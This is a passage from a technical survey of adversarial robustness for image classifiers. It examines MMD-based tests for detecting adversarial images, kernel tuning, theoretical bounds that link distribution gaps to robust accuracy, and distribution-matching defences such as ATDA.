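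In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got the same failure. They used six attacks: FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, an iterated form of FGSM called BIM, the optimization-based Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), and Square, which needs no gradients. They attributed the trouble to three flaws in the earlier tests:

- A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all regions of the data alike, so it needs many images to pick up a difference confined to some of them.
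- Nobody had tuned the bandwidth.
- The permutation test assumes that images are independent, and adversarial images may not be. An attacker might, for example, make several adversarial versions of one photograph.

Only the first two flaws can explain why the test missed attacks. Dependence between observations instead causes too many false alarms, because random splits then understate how much samples vary by chance. Gao and colleagues replaced the permutation test with a wild bootstrap, which estimates the chance variation while allowing for this dependence. They also found that a Gaussian kernel on pixels detected far more attacks once they had tuned its bandwidth, so the original failure was partly due to a poorly chosen bandwidth.

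### Deep kernels

Their main remedy was to compare images partly through the features of the attacked classifier. They measured the MMD between clean and adversarial data at five layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and found larger gaps near the output than in the earlier layers. This fits how attacks work, since the attacker chooses a perturbation for its effect on the output. The deep kernel they built combines features and pixels:

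$$k(x,z) = \big[(1-\beta)\,s(x,z) + \beta\big]\,q(x,z)$$

Here $x$ and $z$ are any two images, $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on their features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on their pixels, and β is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose an attacked image is 1.74 from its original in pixel space, where the bandwidth is 20, and three bandwidths from it in feature space. Then the pixel kernel $q$ is 0.996 and the feature kernel $s$ is 0.011. With β = 0.1, the deep kernel gives a similarity of 0.11. The MMD² between the two images is then 1.78, compared with 0.0076 for the pixel kernel alone.

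Using $s$ alone would give an even larger value, but the kernel would no longer be guaranteed to be characteristic. A classifier discards much of the information in an image, and two distributions that differ only in that information have identical features. The β term restores the guarantee. Multiplied out, the kernel is the sum of $(1-\beta)\,s\,q$ and $\beta q$, so its MMD² is the sum of their contributions. The contribution from $\beta q$ is β times the MMD² of a Gaussian kernel on pixels, which is positive whenever the distributions differ. The other contribution can't be negative, so the total is also positive whenever they differ.

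This guarantee matters less for training than for testing. If two images have identical features at the layer just before the output, the classifier gives them the same prediction, so any remaining difference in pixels is harmless. Like any comparison of raw pixels, the pixel term also gives the classifier nothing to learn from.

### Tuning a kernel for test power

The deep kernel has three settings: β and the two bandwidths. Choosing them to make MMD² as large as possible would be a mistake. Multiplying any kernel by ten multiplies MMD² by ten, but it multiplies the random variation in the estimate by ten as well. Gao and colleagues therefore maximized the ratio

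$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_H},$$

where $\sigma_H$ measures the noise in the estimate. With $n$ images in each sample, the standard deviation of the estimate is about $\sigma_H/\sqrt{n}$ when the two distributions differ.

The reason for choosing this ratio comes from the formula for test power. For a large sample, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value. If the test rejects when $n$ times the estimate exceeds a threshold $r$, its power is about

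$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_H} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_H}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. (The full version has an extra constant to allow for dependence between images.) As $n$ grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the ratio $J$ largely determines the power.

Suppose kernel A gives an MMD² of 0.02 with $\sigma_H$ = 0.4, while kernel B gives 0.01 with $\sigma_H$ = 0.1. A has the larger MMD², but its ratio of MMD² to $\sigma_H$ is 0.05, compared with 0.1 for B. A test with kernel A would therefore need four times as many images as one with kernel B to make the first term equally large.

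Both quantities in the ratio have to be estimated from data. The numerator is the paired estimate of MMD². For the denominator, Gao and colleagues measured how much the average contribution to that estimate varies from image to image. They added a tiny constant to avoid division by zero and tuned the kernel's settings by gradient ascent. The images used for tuning must be separate from those used for the test, or the kernel will be fitted to accidental differences between the two samples and the test will count them as real.

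They called the resulting test SAMMD, for semantic-aware MMD. In each of 20 runs, they tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images and tested it on 100 random subsets of the remaining data. Perturbation budgets ranged from ε = 6/255 to 20/255. SAMMD had higher power than six earlier two-sample tests against all six attacks, and this held when they varied the budget, the number of images and the share of clean images in the sample. An ablation supported the choice of features. With the same wild bootstrap, the deep kernel beat both a tuned Gaussian kernel on pixels and a kernel with a specially trained network.

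SAMMD also detected images from an attack designed to evade it, which added SAMMD's test statistic to the attack's objective. Only 61% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. However, the attacker optimized against a version of SAMMD with fixed settings, whereas the actual test retunes its kernel on part of the data it receives. An attacker who anticipated the retuning might do better.

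### How much signal the features carry

Zhou, Tian and colleagues report exact detection rates for SAMMD in *USAD*, which compares it with newer tests. They used much smaller samples, usually 50 adversarial images, and included only images that had fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, SAMMD's power against five attacks was between 0.95 and 1.00 at ε = 8/255, but between 0.15 and 0.19 at ε = 1/255. MMD on the features of an undefended classifier therefore detects attacks reliably at 8/255, the budget most common in robustness papers.

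SAMMD's power varies a good deal between networks, so the reported figures are best read as rough guides. Against PGD at ε = 4/255, its power was 0.37 for WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it was 0.45 for ResNet-50 and 0.95 for a vision transformer. The ResNet-18 figure on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, because the paper gives both 0.83 and 0.56 for what looks like the same experiment.

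Detection also depends on which network supplies the kernel's features. When Zhou and colleagues made AutoAttack images against WideResNet-28 but compared them using ResNet-18's features, SAMMD's power was 0.39. For images made against ResNet-18 itself, it was 0.99 or higher. Adversarial training is the easier case, because the attack targets the network that supplies the features.

Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD is poorly suited to this task because attacks change the spread of features more than their average position. They propose two alternatives. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the two sets of features are spread in the kernel's space. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds 200 small random disturbances to each image, records how its features vary in response, and compares these patterns between the two samples. The USAD test combines VD and PCD. The table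 gives the power of each test against PGD at ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10. MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are MMD tests that combine several kernels, here limited to two kernels each.

| Test | 10 adversarial images | 50 adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| MMDAgg | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| PCD | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| VD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| USAD | 1.00 | 1.00 |

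MMD with a Gaussian kernel can detect differences in spread, despite VD's large lead. The spread of the clean distribution in the kernel's space is $1 - \|\mu_P\|^2$, where $\mu_P$ is its mean embedding. If the clean and adversarial spreads differ, their mean embeddings have different lengths, so MMD must be positive. Since neither embedding is longer than 1, MMD² is at least a quarter of VD, which is the squared difference between the two spreads. VD's advantage must therefore be that it stands out better from the noise in a small sample. PCD is itself a squared MMD, with a kernel that compares response patterns instead of features.

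MMD-DUAL has more than twice SAMMD's power with ten images, which also suggests that much of SAMMD's weakness comes from its kernel. MMD with better kernels comes much closer to the newer statistics in power.

Every test has less power when the sample mixes clean and adversarial images. When 60% of the 50 images were adversarial, SAMMD's power fell from 0.83 to 0.34, and at 20% it was 0.05, no better than the false alarm rate. The dilution rule in the previous section predicts a steep fall, since a 20% share leaves only 4% of the original MMD². VD still had a power of 0.78 at 20%.

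VD was the most sensitive statistic in ordinary conditions, but it was also easy to suppress. When Zhou and colleagues designed attacks to keep VD low while still fooling the classifier, VD's power with ten images dropped from 1.00 to 0.19. PCD's power fell only from 0.49 to 0.39, and USAD kept a power of 0.82. A network trained to minimize such a statistic can similarly lower it without removing the danger it is supposed to indicate.

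All of this evidence comes from undefended classifiers. Adversarial training already brings clean and attacked features closer together, so a kernel that detects attacks on an ordinary network may detect a much smaller difference on a partly robust one. Neither paper measured this, although a defender using MMD as a loss would be applying it to a partly robust network.

### Freezing the kernel or learning it during training

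A detection test adjusts the kernel while the classifier stays fixed, but robustness training also changes the classifier, and the defender has to decide whether to keep adjusting the kernel.

The simpler option is to tune the kernel once and then freeze it, which gives the network a fixed measure to minimize and avoids repeated tuning. If the frozen kernel contains a copy of the original classifier, however, its value depends only on the images and not on the weights of the classifier being trained. The defender can still use it to train a component that alters images, and one defence reuses the tuned deep kernel to train a denoiser. Training the classifier itself requires a kernel that uses the classifier's current features, so the defender can freeze only the kernel's other settings.

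A frozen kernel can also become outdated. The defender tunes it to the initial differences between clean and adversarial data. Once training removes those, the remaining differences may lie at a scale where the kernel barely responds. The loss would then be close to zero even though the two distributions still differed.

The alternative is to learn the kernel jointly with the network:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\omega}\;\mathrm{MMD}^2_{k_\omega}\big(\text{clean features}_\theta,\ \text{adversarial features}_\theta\big)$$

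θ denotes the network's weights and ω the kernel's settings. Training alternates between adjusting the kernel to make the remaining gap as large as possible and adjusting the network to reduce it. Generative adversarial networks train in much the same way, with one network producing images and another learning to tell them from real ones. Adversarial training already includes an inner maximization, the search for the perturbation, so joint learning adds a second one to each training step.

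Min-max games of this kind can be unstable, and the table of bandwidths shows one way they can fail. If the kernel update only maximizes MMD² for two points, it selects the narrowest bandwidth available, where MMD² is almost 2 and its slope is almost zero, so the network gets almost no gradient. Something similar can happen when clean and adversarial features form two tight, well-separated clusters, because many bandwidths between the size of a cluster and the distance between the clusters give a value near 2.

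Maximizing the ratio $J$ accounts for noise in the estimate, but it doesn't guarantee a useful slope either. Training the network to minimize $J$ is also risky, because the network could lower the ratio by making the estimate noisier. A defender can avoid this second problem by using $J$ to choose the kernel and plain MMD² to train the network.

### When a network shrinks its features

With a fixed bandwidth, the network can also reduce the loss by shrinking its features, a problem that doesn't arise in detection. Suppose a clean and an adversarial feature are 1 apart and σ = 1, which gives an MMD² of 0.787. If the network divides all its features by ten, the distance becomes 0.1 and MMD² drops to 0.010, a reduction by a factor of almost 80. The final layer can multiply its weights by ten to compensate, so every prediction on clean and attacked images stays the same and robust accuracy doesn't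 change.

Adding more fixed bandwidths makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. With bandwidths of 0.1, 1 and 10, the same shrinkage lowers the summed MMD² from 2.80 to 0.80, and further shrinkage lowers it towards zero.

If the defender recomputes the bandwidth from the median distance in each batch, the network can't lower the discrepancy just by shrinking its features. A Gaussian kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to bandwidth. If the network divides its features by ten, the median distance also falls by a factor of ten, so every kernel value stays the same. The same holds for a sum of Gaussian kernels if each bandwidth is a fixed multiple of the median.

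If the code treats the recomputed bandwidth as a constant when computing the gradient, each update can still push the features to shrink, even though the next batch's bandwidth will cancel any gain. Letting the gradient pass through the median removes this push, because the loss then no longer depends on the features' overall scale. The defender also needs a small lower limit on the bandwidth, in case the features collapse to a single point and the median becomes zero.

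Even then, the network can change the median relative to the size of the attack's effect. Suppose an attack moves a feature by a distance of 1 and the median distance between features is 2, which gives a two-point MMD² of 0.235. If the network spreads its features until the median is 4 while the attack still moves them by 1, MMD² falls to 0.062. This may improve robustness if the extra distance separates the classes, since the attack must then move an image's features farther to change the prediction. But if the features spread out in directions that the final layer ignores, the loss falls just as much while the images remain as easy to misclassify.

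## Does a smaller gap between the distributions imply a more robust classifier?

Reducing the MMD between clean and adversarial data is useful only if it also reduces the classifier's errors. A classifier's risk is its average loss on a distribution. Clean risk is measured on clean examples and adversarial risk on the outputs of one attack. With the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, adversarial risk is 100% minus robust accuracy. Two bounds relate the gap between the distributions to the gap between the risks, but each depends on a condition that a neural network can easily violate.

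### A bound from the kernel's function space

MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function with norm at most 1 can show. The classifier's loss is also a function of the input. If it belongs to the kernel's function space and has norm at most $C$, dividing it by $C$ puts it in the unit ball, so

$$|\text{adversarial risk} - \text{clean risk}| \le C \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q).$$

Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, proved that the risk on any distribution within an MMD of $r$ from $P$ exceeds the clean risk by at most $r$ times the norm of the loss.

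The bound is weak when $C$ is large. A function with norm $C$ can change by at most $C\sqrt{2-2k(x,y)}$ between two points, so a loss that climbs from 0 to 1 over a short distance $d$ must have a norm of at least about $\sigma/d$. If it climbs within a hundredth of the bandwidth $\sigma$, $C$ is at least about 100, and the bound does not rule out a rise in risk from 0 to 1 even when the MMD is only 0.01. Attackers look for places like these, where a small change in the input changes the prediction.

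That figure is only a minimum, and with a Gaussian kernel the true norm can be far larger. A bump-shaped function of width $s$ belongs to the kernel's space only if $s$ exceeds $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71σ. The norm also grows with the number of dimensions. In the 512-dimensional feature space of ResNet-18, a round bump of width 0.9σ and height 1 has a norm of about 1,400.

Common losses don't belong to the space. The 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, whereas every function in a Gaussian kernel's space is continuous. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit if the features have none, and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that an unbounded loss lies outside the space of a bounded kernel. Its norm is then infinite. If an attack moves 1% of the features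 to a place where the cross-entropy is 1,000, the average loss rises by about 10, but MMD with a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 0.014.

Staib and Jegelka note that functions in the space can often approximate a loss outside it as closely as one likes. The approximation error is then added to the bound, but approximating a sharp jump more closely requires a function with a larger norm, so $C$ grows as the error shrinks.

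The norm also explains why shrinking the features does not improve robustness. In the earlier example, dividing a network's features by ten reduced the MMD between two points from 0.887 to 0.100. If the loss is 0 at one point and 1 at the other, the smallest possible $C$ rises from 1.13 to 10, and the product of $C$ and the MMD stays at 1. A fall in MMD suggests greater robustness only if $C$ hasn't risen to match, and a defence that adds MMD to its loss does not normally track $C$.

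Older bounds for domain adaptation avoid this difficulty by making assumptions. *Scatter Component Analysis* (2015) gives a bound for squared loss and a universal kernel, meaning a kernel whose functions can approximate any continuous function. A lemma in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) requires both the classifier and the true labelling rule to lie in the kernel's unit ball. A deep network with sharp decision boundaries usually won't meet that requirement.

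### A bound with no extra constant

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, took a route that needs no smoothness. They measured the gap with the L1 divergence,

$$d_1(P,Q) = 2\sup_{B}\,|P(B) - Q(B)|,$$

where $B$ can be any (measurable) set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. For two classes and the 0–1 loss, their Theorem 1 is

$$\text{adversarial risk} \le \text{clean risk} + d_1(P,Q).$$

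The proof relies on attacks leaving the true label unchanged, so a single labelling rule is correct for both clean and attacked images. Let $B$ be the set of inputs on which the classifier disagrees with that rule. Clean risk is $P(B)$ and adversarial risk is $Q(B)$, so they differ by at most the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ on any set, which is $d_1/2$. The last term of the published bound is therefore twice as large as necessary.

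The classical result for domain adaptation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Apart from an allowance for finite samples, it is

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers the learner can choose from, and $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ resembles $d_1$ but is computed only over sets on which two of those classifiers disagree. The constant λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. If no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ classifies both photographs and sketches well, λ is large, and a small divergence between the two distributions does not guarantee low target error.

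Zhang and colleagues argue that such a constant can stop a smaller discrepancy from reducing the target risk, and that adversarial defence avoids the problem because clean and adversarial examples share labels. This is correct but incomplete, because much of the difference comes from the choice of divergence. Ben-David and colleagues also proved a version of the bound with $d_1$, in which the extra term is the average difference between the two labelling rules. When the rules agree, that term is zero and the bound is exactly the one in *DDAD*.

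They moved on from this version for two reasons. Nobody can estimate $d_1$ accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also inflates the bound because it considers every possible set, including many that don't match the errors of any classifier under consideration. Dropping λ therefore means using a divergence that the defender can't measure accurately.

### How much the bound rules out

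Risk cannot exceed 1, but $d_1$ can be as large as 2. For a classifier with a clean risk of 5%, the published bound is therefore uninformative once $d_1$ reaches 0.95.

$d_1$ is larger when clean and attacked images are easier to tell apart. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and some detector identifies single images correctly with probability $a$. Then $d_1$ is at least $2(2a-1)$. If the detector is right 75% of the time, $d_1$ is at least 1, which makes the published bound vacuous. At 95%, $d_1$ is at least 1.8, and even the halved bound on adversarial risk is at least 95% for a classifier with 5% clean risk. The halved bound can guarantee an adversarial risk below 50% for that classifier only if every possible detector is right less than 72.5% of the time. The detectors in the previous section judged whole batches, which is easier than judging single images, so their results don't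 determine the value of $d_1$.

The bound can be informative when an attack alters few inputs. If the attack leaves 90% of images unchanged and makes the other 10% unlike any clean image, $d_1$ is 0.2, and the halved bound limits the rise in risk to 10 percentage points.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues minimize MMD instead, because $d_1$ has no unbiased estimator, but their theorem doesn't carry over to MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is never larger than $d_1$, so a small $d_1$ guarantees a small MMD, but a defender needs a small MMD to guarantee a small $d_1$. For example, if all the clean data are at one point and all the adversarial data are at another point 0.01 away, then with σ = 1, MMD² is about 0.0001 while $d_1$ is 2.

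The same example weakens an argument they make about attackers. They reason that an attacker must bring the adversarial distribution closer to the clean one to evade a detector based on distributional discrepancy, and that this lowers the limit on the damage. They suggest that this helps explain why such detectors resist adaptive attacks. The argument would work if the detector measured $d_1$, but an attacker facing an MMD detector has to reduce only MMD, which is possible with $d_1$ still at its maximum.

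The bound also applies to one attack at a time. If training makes the outputs of FGSM match clean data, $d_1$ is zero for FGSM but may still be 2 for PGD. Mądry and colleagues report networks that were trained on FGSM and had no robustness to PGD, so this is a practical concern. A guarantee against every permitted attack would have to use the largest divergence that any of them can produce. The bound behind DART, one of the methods in the next section, has this form.

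### Why features may not keep the shared labels

The assumption of shared labels is reasonable for images, but training a classifier changes its features, and for features the assumption may be false.

Attack A from the first section is an example. In a two-value version of it, clean cats are at −1 and clean dogs at +1, in equal numbers, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign. The attack swaps the two classes, which leaves MMD and $d_1$ at zero but reduces accuracy from 100% to 0%.

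Theorem 1 would give an adversarial risk of zero for these features, but the actual risk is 1, because the theorem's assumption no longer holds. The feature value −1 belongs to cats among clean examples and to dogs among attacked ones, so no single labelling rule on the feature is correct for both. The extra term in Ben-David and colleagues' $d_1$ bound, the average difference between labelling rules, is now 1 and makes the bound exact. Their λ is also 1, since any classifier that uses this feature is right about one population at each value and wrong about the other. For the pixels of the same images, the attacked cats are not copies of clean dogs and the bound holds, but $d_1$ can be 2, which makes the bound useless.

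*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which the matching itself creates the conflict. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −½ have the label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ have the label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either set. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and match perfectly. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features. Any classifier on these features has source and target error rates that add up to 1, so λ rises from 0 to 1.

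*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that the training objective may not distinguish a good match from a bad one. In its example, each input has two coordinates, and the label depends on the sign of the second. The coordinates have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A network that keeps either coordinate and drops the other gets perfectly matched features and no source errors, so the objective has the same value whichever one it keeps. However, the network makes no target errors if it keeps the second coordinate and gets every target example wrong if it keeps the first.

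The general cause is that a network gives many inputs the same feature vector. The vector's label is then an average over those inputs, weighted by how common each is, and the weights differ between the two distributions. Johansson and colleagues point out that the two averages are sure to agree only if the map from inputs to features is invertible. An image classifier's map isn't invertible because it discards information, which is largely why the classifier is useful. Johansson and colleagues also show that restricting the learner to one set of features can't lower λ and may raise it, unobserved, while training closes the gap.

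A denoiser has the same weakness even though its output is an image. It could turn an attacked image of a cat into a convincing clean image of a dog. The outputs as a set would look like clean data, but the correct label for that image would still be the original image's label, "cat".

A larger MMD does not necessarily mean a less robust classifier, either. Johansson and colleagues compare two adaptation problems. In the first, the source data cover the whole target region, while in the second, much of the target lies outside the region the source data cover. Only the first gives the learner enough information to find the right classifier, yet it has the larger MMD. An attack that pushed features deeper into the regions where their own class is common could likewise raise MMD without causing any errors.

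### Bringing the labels back in

A defender knows the labels of the attacked images, so one remedy is to add a classification loss on adversarial examples to the MMD term, as Zhang and colleagues do when they train their denoiser. In the class-swap example, suppose the classifier uses the feature as its log-odds for "dog". The cross-entropy on attacked examples is then 1.31 when the classes are swapped and 0.31 when they are not. MMD is zero in both cases, so only the classification loss penalises the swap.

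The MMD term can even prevent training from correcting the attacked features. To return to the correct side, these features have to pass through zero, where their MMD² from the clean features is 0.35 with σ = 1. If the defender gives MMD² more than about 1.1 times the weight of the classification loss, gradient descent on the attacked features stalls before they reach zero, assuming that the classifier and the clean features stay fixed. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, so gradient descent may have a route that avoids the stall, but the example is a reason not to weight the matching term too heavily. Training with a classification loss on adversarial examples is already adversarial training, so adding MMD is useful only if it improves on that.

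The alternative is to match within each class, comparing attacked cats only with clean cats. In the class-swap example, the MMD² within each class is 1.73 instead of zero, and its gradient moves the attacked features back to the correct side. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transfer from simulation to the real world, describes the same failure of overall matching, where one class in simulation overlaps a different class from the real world in the shared feature space.

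Class-conditional matching also repairs the theory. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$, the same for clean and attacked data, and let $P_y$ and $Q_y$ be the distributions of clean and attacked features in that class. For a classifier that sees only the features,

$$\text{adversarial risk} \le \text{clean risk} + \tfrac12 \sum_y \pi_y\, d_1(P_y, Q_y).$$

This bound needs no shared labelling rule on the features, because the label is fixed within each term. If the clean and adversarial distributions match exactly within every class, robust accuracy against that attack equals clean accuracy. The other objections still apply, since the bound uses $d_1$ rather than MMD and covers only one attack.

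Equal class shares matter for overall matching as well. Zhao and colleagues prove that if two populations contain the classes in different proportions, making their features identical forces some errors. For example, if half of the clean batch and nine tenths of the adversarial batch are cats, the error rates on the two batches must then add up to at least 7%. Their experiments used digits from three datasets with different class proportions, and matched features using a second network trained to tell the domains apart rather than MMD. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. A defender who attacks every image in the batch once keeps the proportions equal, but keeping only the successful attacks may change them.

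Matching within classes leaves fewer samples for each estimate. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has about 13 per class, so the pairwise part of the biased estimate, described in the previous sections, has a weight of 1/13 instead of 1/128. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most of those that appear in a batch of 128 would appear only once. With only one image and its attacked copy in a class, the biased estimate reduces to pairwise matching.

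### Do the gap and robustness go together in trained networks?

These examples show that a small gap and poor robustness can occur together, but not that they do in practice. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) provides some evidence from 48 small networks, each trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Three networks trained on only clean images. The other 45 went through adversarial training, one for each combination of three attacks, five budgets and three random starts.

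The attacks were FGSM and two other single-step attacks that scale the gradient differently. The ℓ2 attack fixes the overall length of the step. The attack labeled ℓ∞ divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by ε and the others move less.

They then compared 1,000 clean test images with their attacked copies at the layer before the output, using three measures:

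- **Normalized displacement:** the average distance between an image and its copy, divided by the median distance between clean images.
- **Neighbourhood recovery:** the share of attacked copies that have their own original among their ten nearest clean neighbours.
- **MMD:** the biased estimate with a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic.

The ℓ∞-trained network looked the most robust when judged by its own attack. At ε = 16/255 it lost 8.9 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 18.6 for the FGSM-trained network and 22.0 for the ℓ2-trained one at the corresponding ℓ2 budget. But when Ismalej and colleagues averaged over all three attacks, its features had shifted more than those of the other two networks. Its displacement was 0.153 and its recovery 55%, worsening to 0.233 and 30% at the largest budget. They conclude that robust accuracy and feature stability can rank the same defences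 in opposite ways.

Much of that reversal comes from testing the networks against attacks of unequal strength. At ε = 8/255, the average FGSM perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.67, and the average ℓ∞ perturbation had a length of 0.16. The undefended network lost 23.2 points under FGSM and 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞-trained network was therefore trained and tested on the same weak attack, while its shift was averaged over attacks that included the two stronger ones.

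Comparing all networks under the same attack is fairer. The table does this at the largest budget (ε = 32/255 for FGSM and a perturbation length of 2 for ℓ2), with MMD² computed on the network's original 64 features.

| Trained on | Accuracy lost to FGSM (points) | MMD² under FGSM | Accuracy lost to ℓ2 (points) | MMD² under ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 85.6 | 0.034 | 80.1 | 0.015 |
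| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.009 | 47.0 | 0.009 |
| ℓ2 attack | 41.2 | 0.015 | 39.8 | 0.007 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.017 | 66.6 | 0.006 |

Under FGSM, the networks rank in the same order by MMD² and by accuracy lost, but the sizes of the differences don't correspond. The ℓ∞-trained network has only a slightly larger MMD² than the ℓ2-trained one but loses 31 points more accuracy. Under the ℓ2 attack, the rankings disagree among the defended networks, where the ℓ∞-trained network has the smallest MMD² but loses by far the most accuracy. The difference in MMD² between it and the ℓ2-trained network is within the variation between random starts, so it is safer to conclude only that two networks with about the same MMD² differed by 27 points in accuracy lost.

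This result depends on the space in which the distributions are compared. The main analysis computed all three measures after compressing the features to three dimensions with M-PHATE, a visualization method that here links each clean image to its attacked copy. In that space, the ℓ∞-trained network's MMD² under the ℓ2 attack is nearly twice that of the other two defended networks, which fits its poor accuracy much better than the figures for the original features do. But the compression discards information and builds the pairing into the data, so the original figures are closer to what a defender would minimize.

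The networks were small, the training set was tiny, and single-step attacks are weak tests of robustness. None of the networks had MMD in its training loss, so the study doesn't test how deliberately reducing MMD affects accuracy.

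## What has distribution matching added to the adversarial training of image classifiers?

Several defences have added a matching term to adversarial training, but the gains look smaller when the defences are tested against stronger attacks. Few of these defences use MMD with a Gaussian kernel. An early one has a loss term called MMD that contains no kernel, and most later ones train a second network to compare clean and adversarial features.

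### The ATDA loss, term by term

Song and colleagues named their defence Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation (ATDA). Each training step takes a batch of clean images, makes one adversarial copy of each with FGSM, and adds up five losses:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac13\left(L_{\text{MMD}} + L_{\text{CORAL}} + L_{\text{margin}}\right)$$

The first two loss terms are the cross-entropy losses on the clean and adversarial images. Used alone, they are equivalent to ordinary single-step adversarial training. The attack uses the network's predicted label instead of the true one because a perturbation computed from the true label can reveal that label to the network.

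The other three terms compare logits, the class scores that a network computes just before turning them into probabilities. Let $z_i$ be the logits of clean image $i$, $z'_i$ those of its adversarial copy, $n$ the number of clean images in the batch and $K$ the number of classes. The term that Song and colleagues call MMD is

$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \frac1K\left\|\frac1n\sum_i z_i - \frac1n\sum_i z'_i\right\|_1,$$

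where the subscript 1 means adding up the absolute differences over all classes. This is only a difference between two averages. MMD with the linear kernel $k(x,y) = x\cdot y$ would be very similar, since it equals the Euclidean distance between the same averages, but a linear kernel isn't characteristic. ATDA's term is zero whenever the average logits agree, however much the two distributions differ otherwise. Results for ATDA are therefore not evidence about MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

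CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the covariances of the clean and adversarial logits. The covariance matrix of the logits measures how much each class score varies and how each pair of scores varies together. $L_{\text{CORAL}}$ is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the clean and adversarial matrices, divided by $K^2$.

Song and colleagues justify this pair of terms by assuming that logits are normally distributed, so that their mean and covariance fully determine the distribution. If the logits aren't normal, the two terms miss the same differences as MMD with a quadratic kernel. The covariances are also hard to estimate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a batch held 32 clean images, far too few to determine a 100 × 100 covariance matrix. The clean and adversarial estimates share much of their error, though, because both come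 from the same pictures.

The margin term uses the labels. Training keeps a running centre for each class in logit space. For every image, clean or adversarial, the term takes the distance to the centre of the image's own class, subtracts the distance to another class's centre, and applies $\ln(1+e^t)$ to the result. It then averages over all images and all other classes. An image at distance 2 from its own centre and 5 from another contributes about 0.05 for that pair; with the distances reversed, it contributes about 3.05. Unlike the two matching terms, the margin term responds when an attack swaps whole classes, although the cross-entropy on adversarial images already does so.

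### Large gains in 2018, and a later test with stronger attacks

Song and colleagues tested ATDA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table compares ATDA with single-step adversarial training. PGD accuracy is robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the network's weights.

| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy, single-step | Clean accuracy, ATDA | PGD accuracy, single-step | PGD accuracy, ATDA |
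|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.9% | 85.5% | 7.4% | 68.6% |
| SVHN | 0.02 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 44.4% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.2% | 84.8% | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 18.0% | 26.2% |

ATDA's large gain on Fashion-MNIST came from preventing overfitting. The single-step network classified 88.8% of FGSM images correctly but only 7.4% of PGD images. On the other three datasets, ATDA gained between 8 and 9 points. But on Fashion-MNIST it classified only 78.2% of FGSM images correctly, about 11 points fewer than the single-step network, and on SVHN it lost 3 to 4 points under attacks made on a different network.

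In an ablation that removed some of the terms, the MMD and CORAL terms together accounted for most of the improvement. The margin term alone usually helped, but not consistently across datasets, and the full method was only slightly better than the version without the margin term. The ablation did not test MMD and CORAL separately, so it doesn't show whether matching the averages mattered.

Song and colleagues also measured the difference in average logits on Fashion-MNIST. Under FGSM it was 2.17 for the undefended network, 5.35 for the single-step network and 0.005 for ATDA. This gap was a poor guide to accuracy under FGSM. The single-step network had more than twice the gap of the undefended one, but it classified 88.8% of FGSM images correctly and the undefended network only 8.3%. The single-step network's gap may have been larger partly because its logits were larger.

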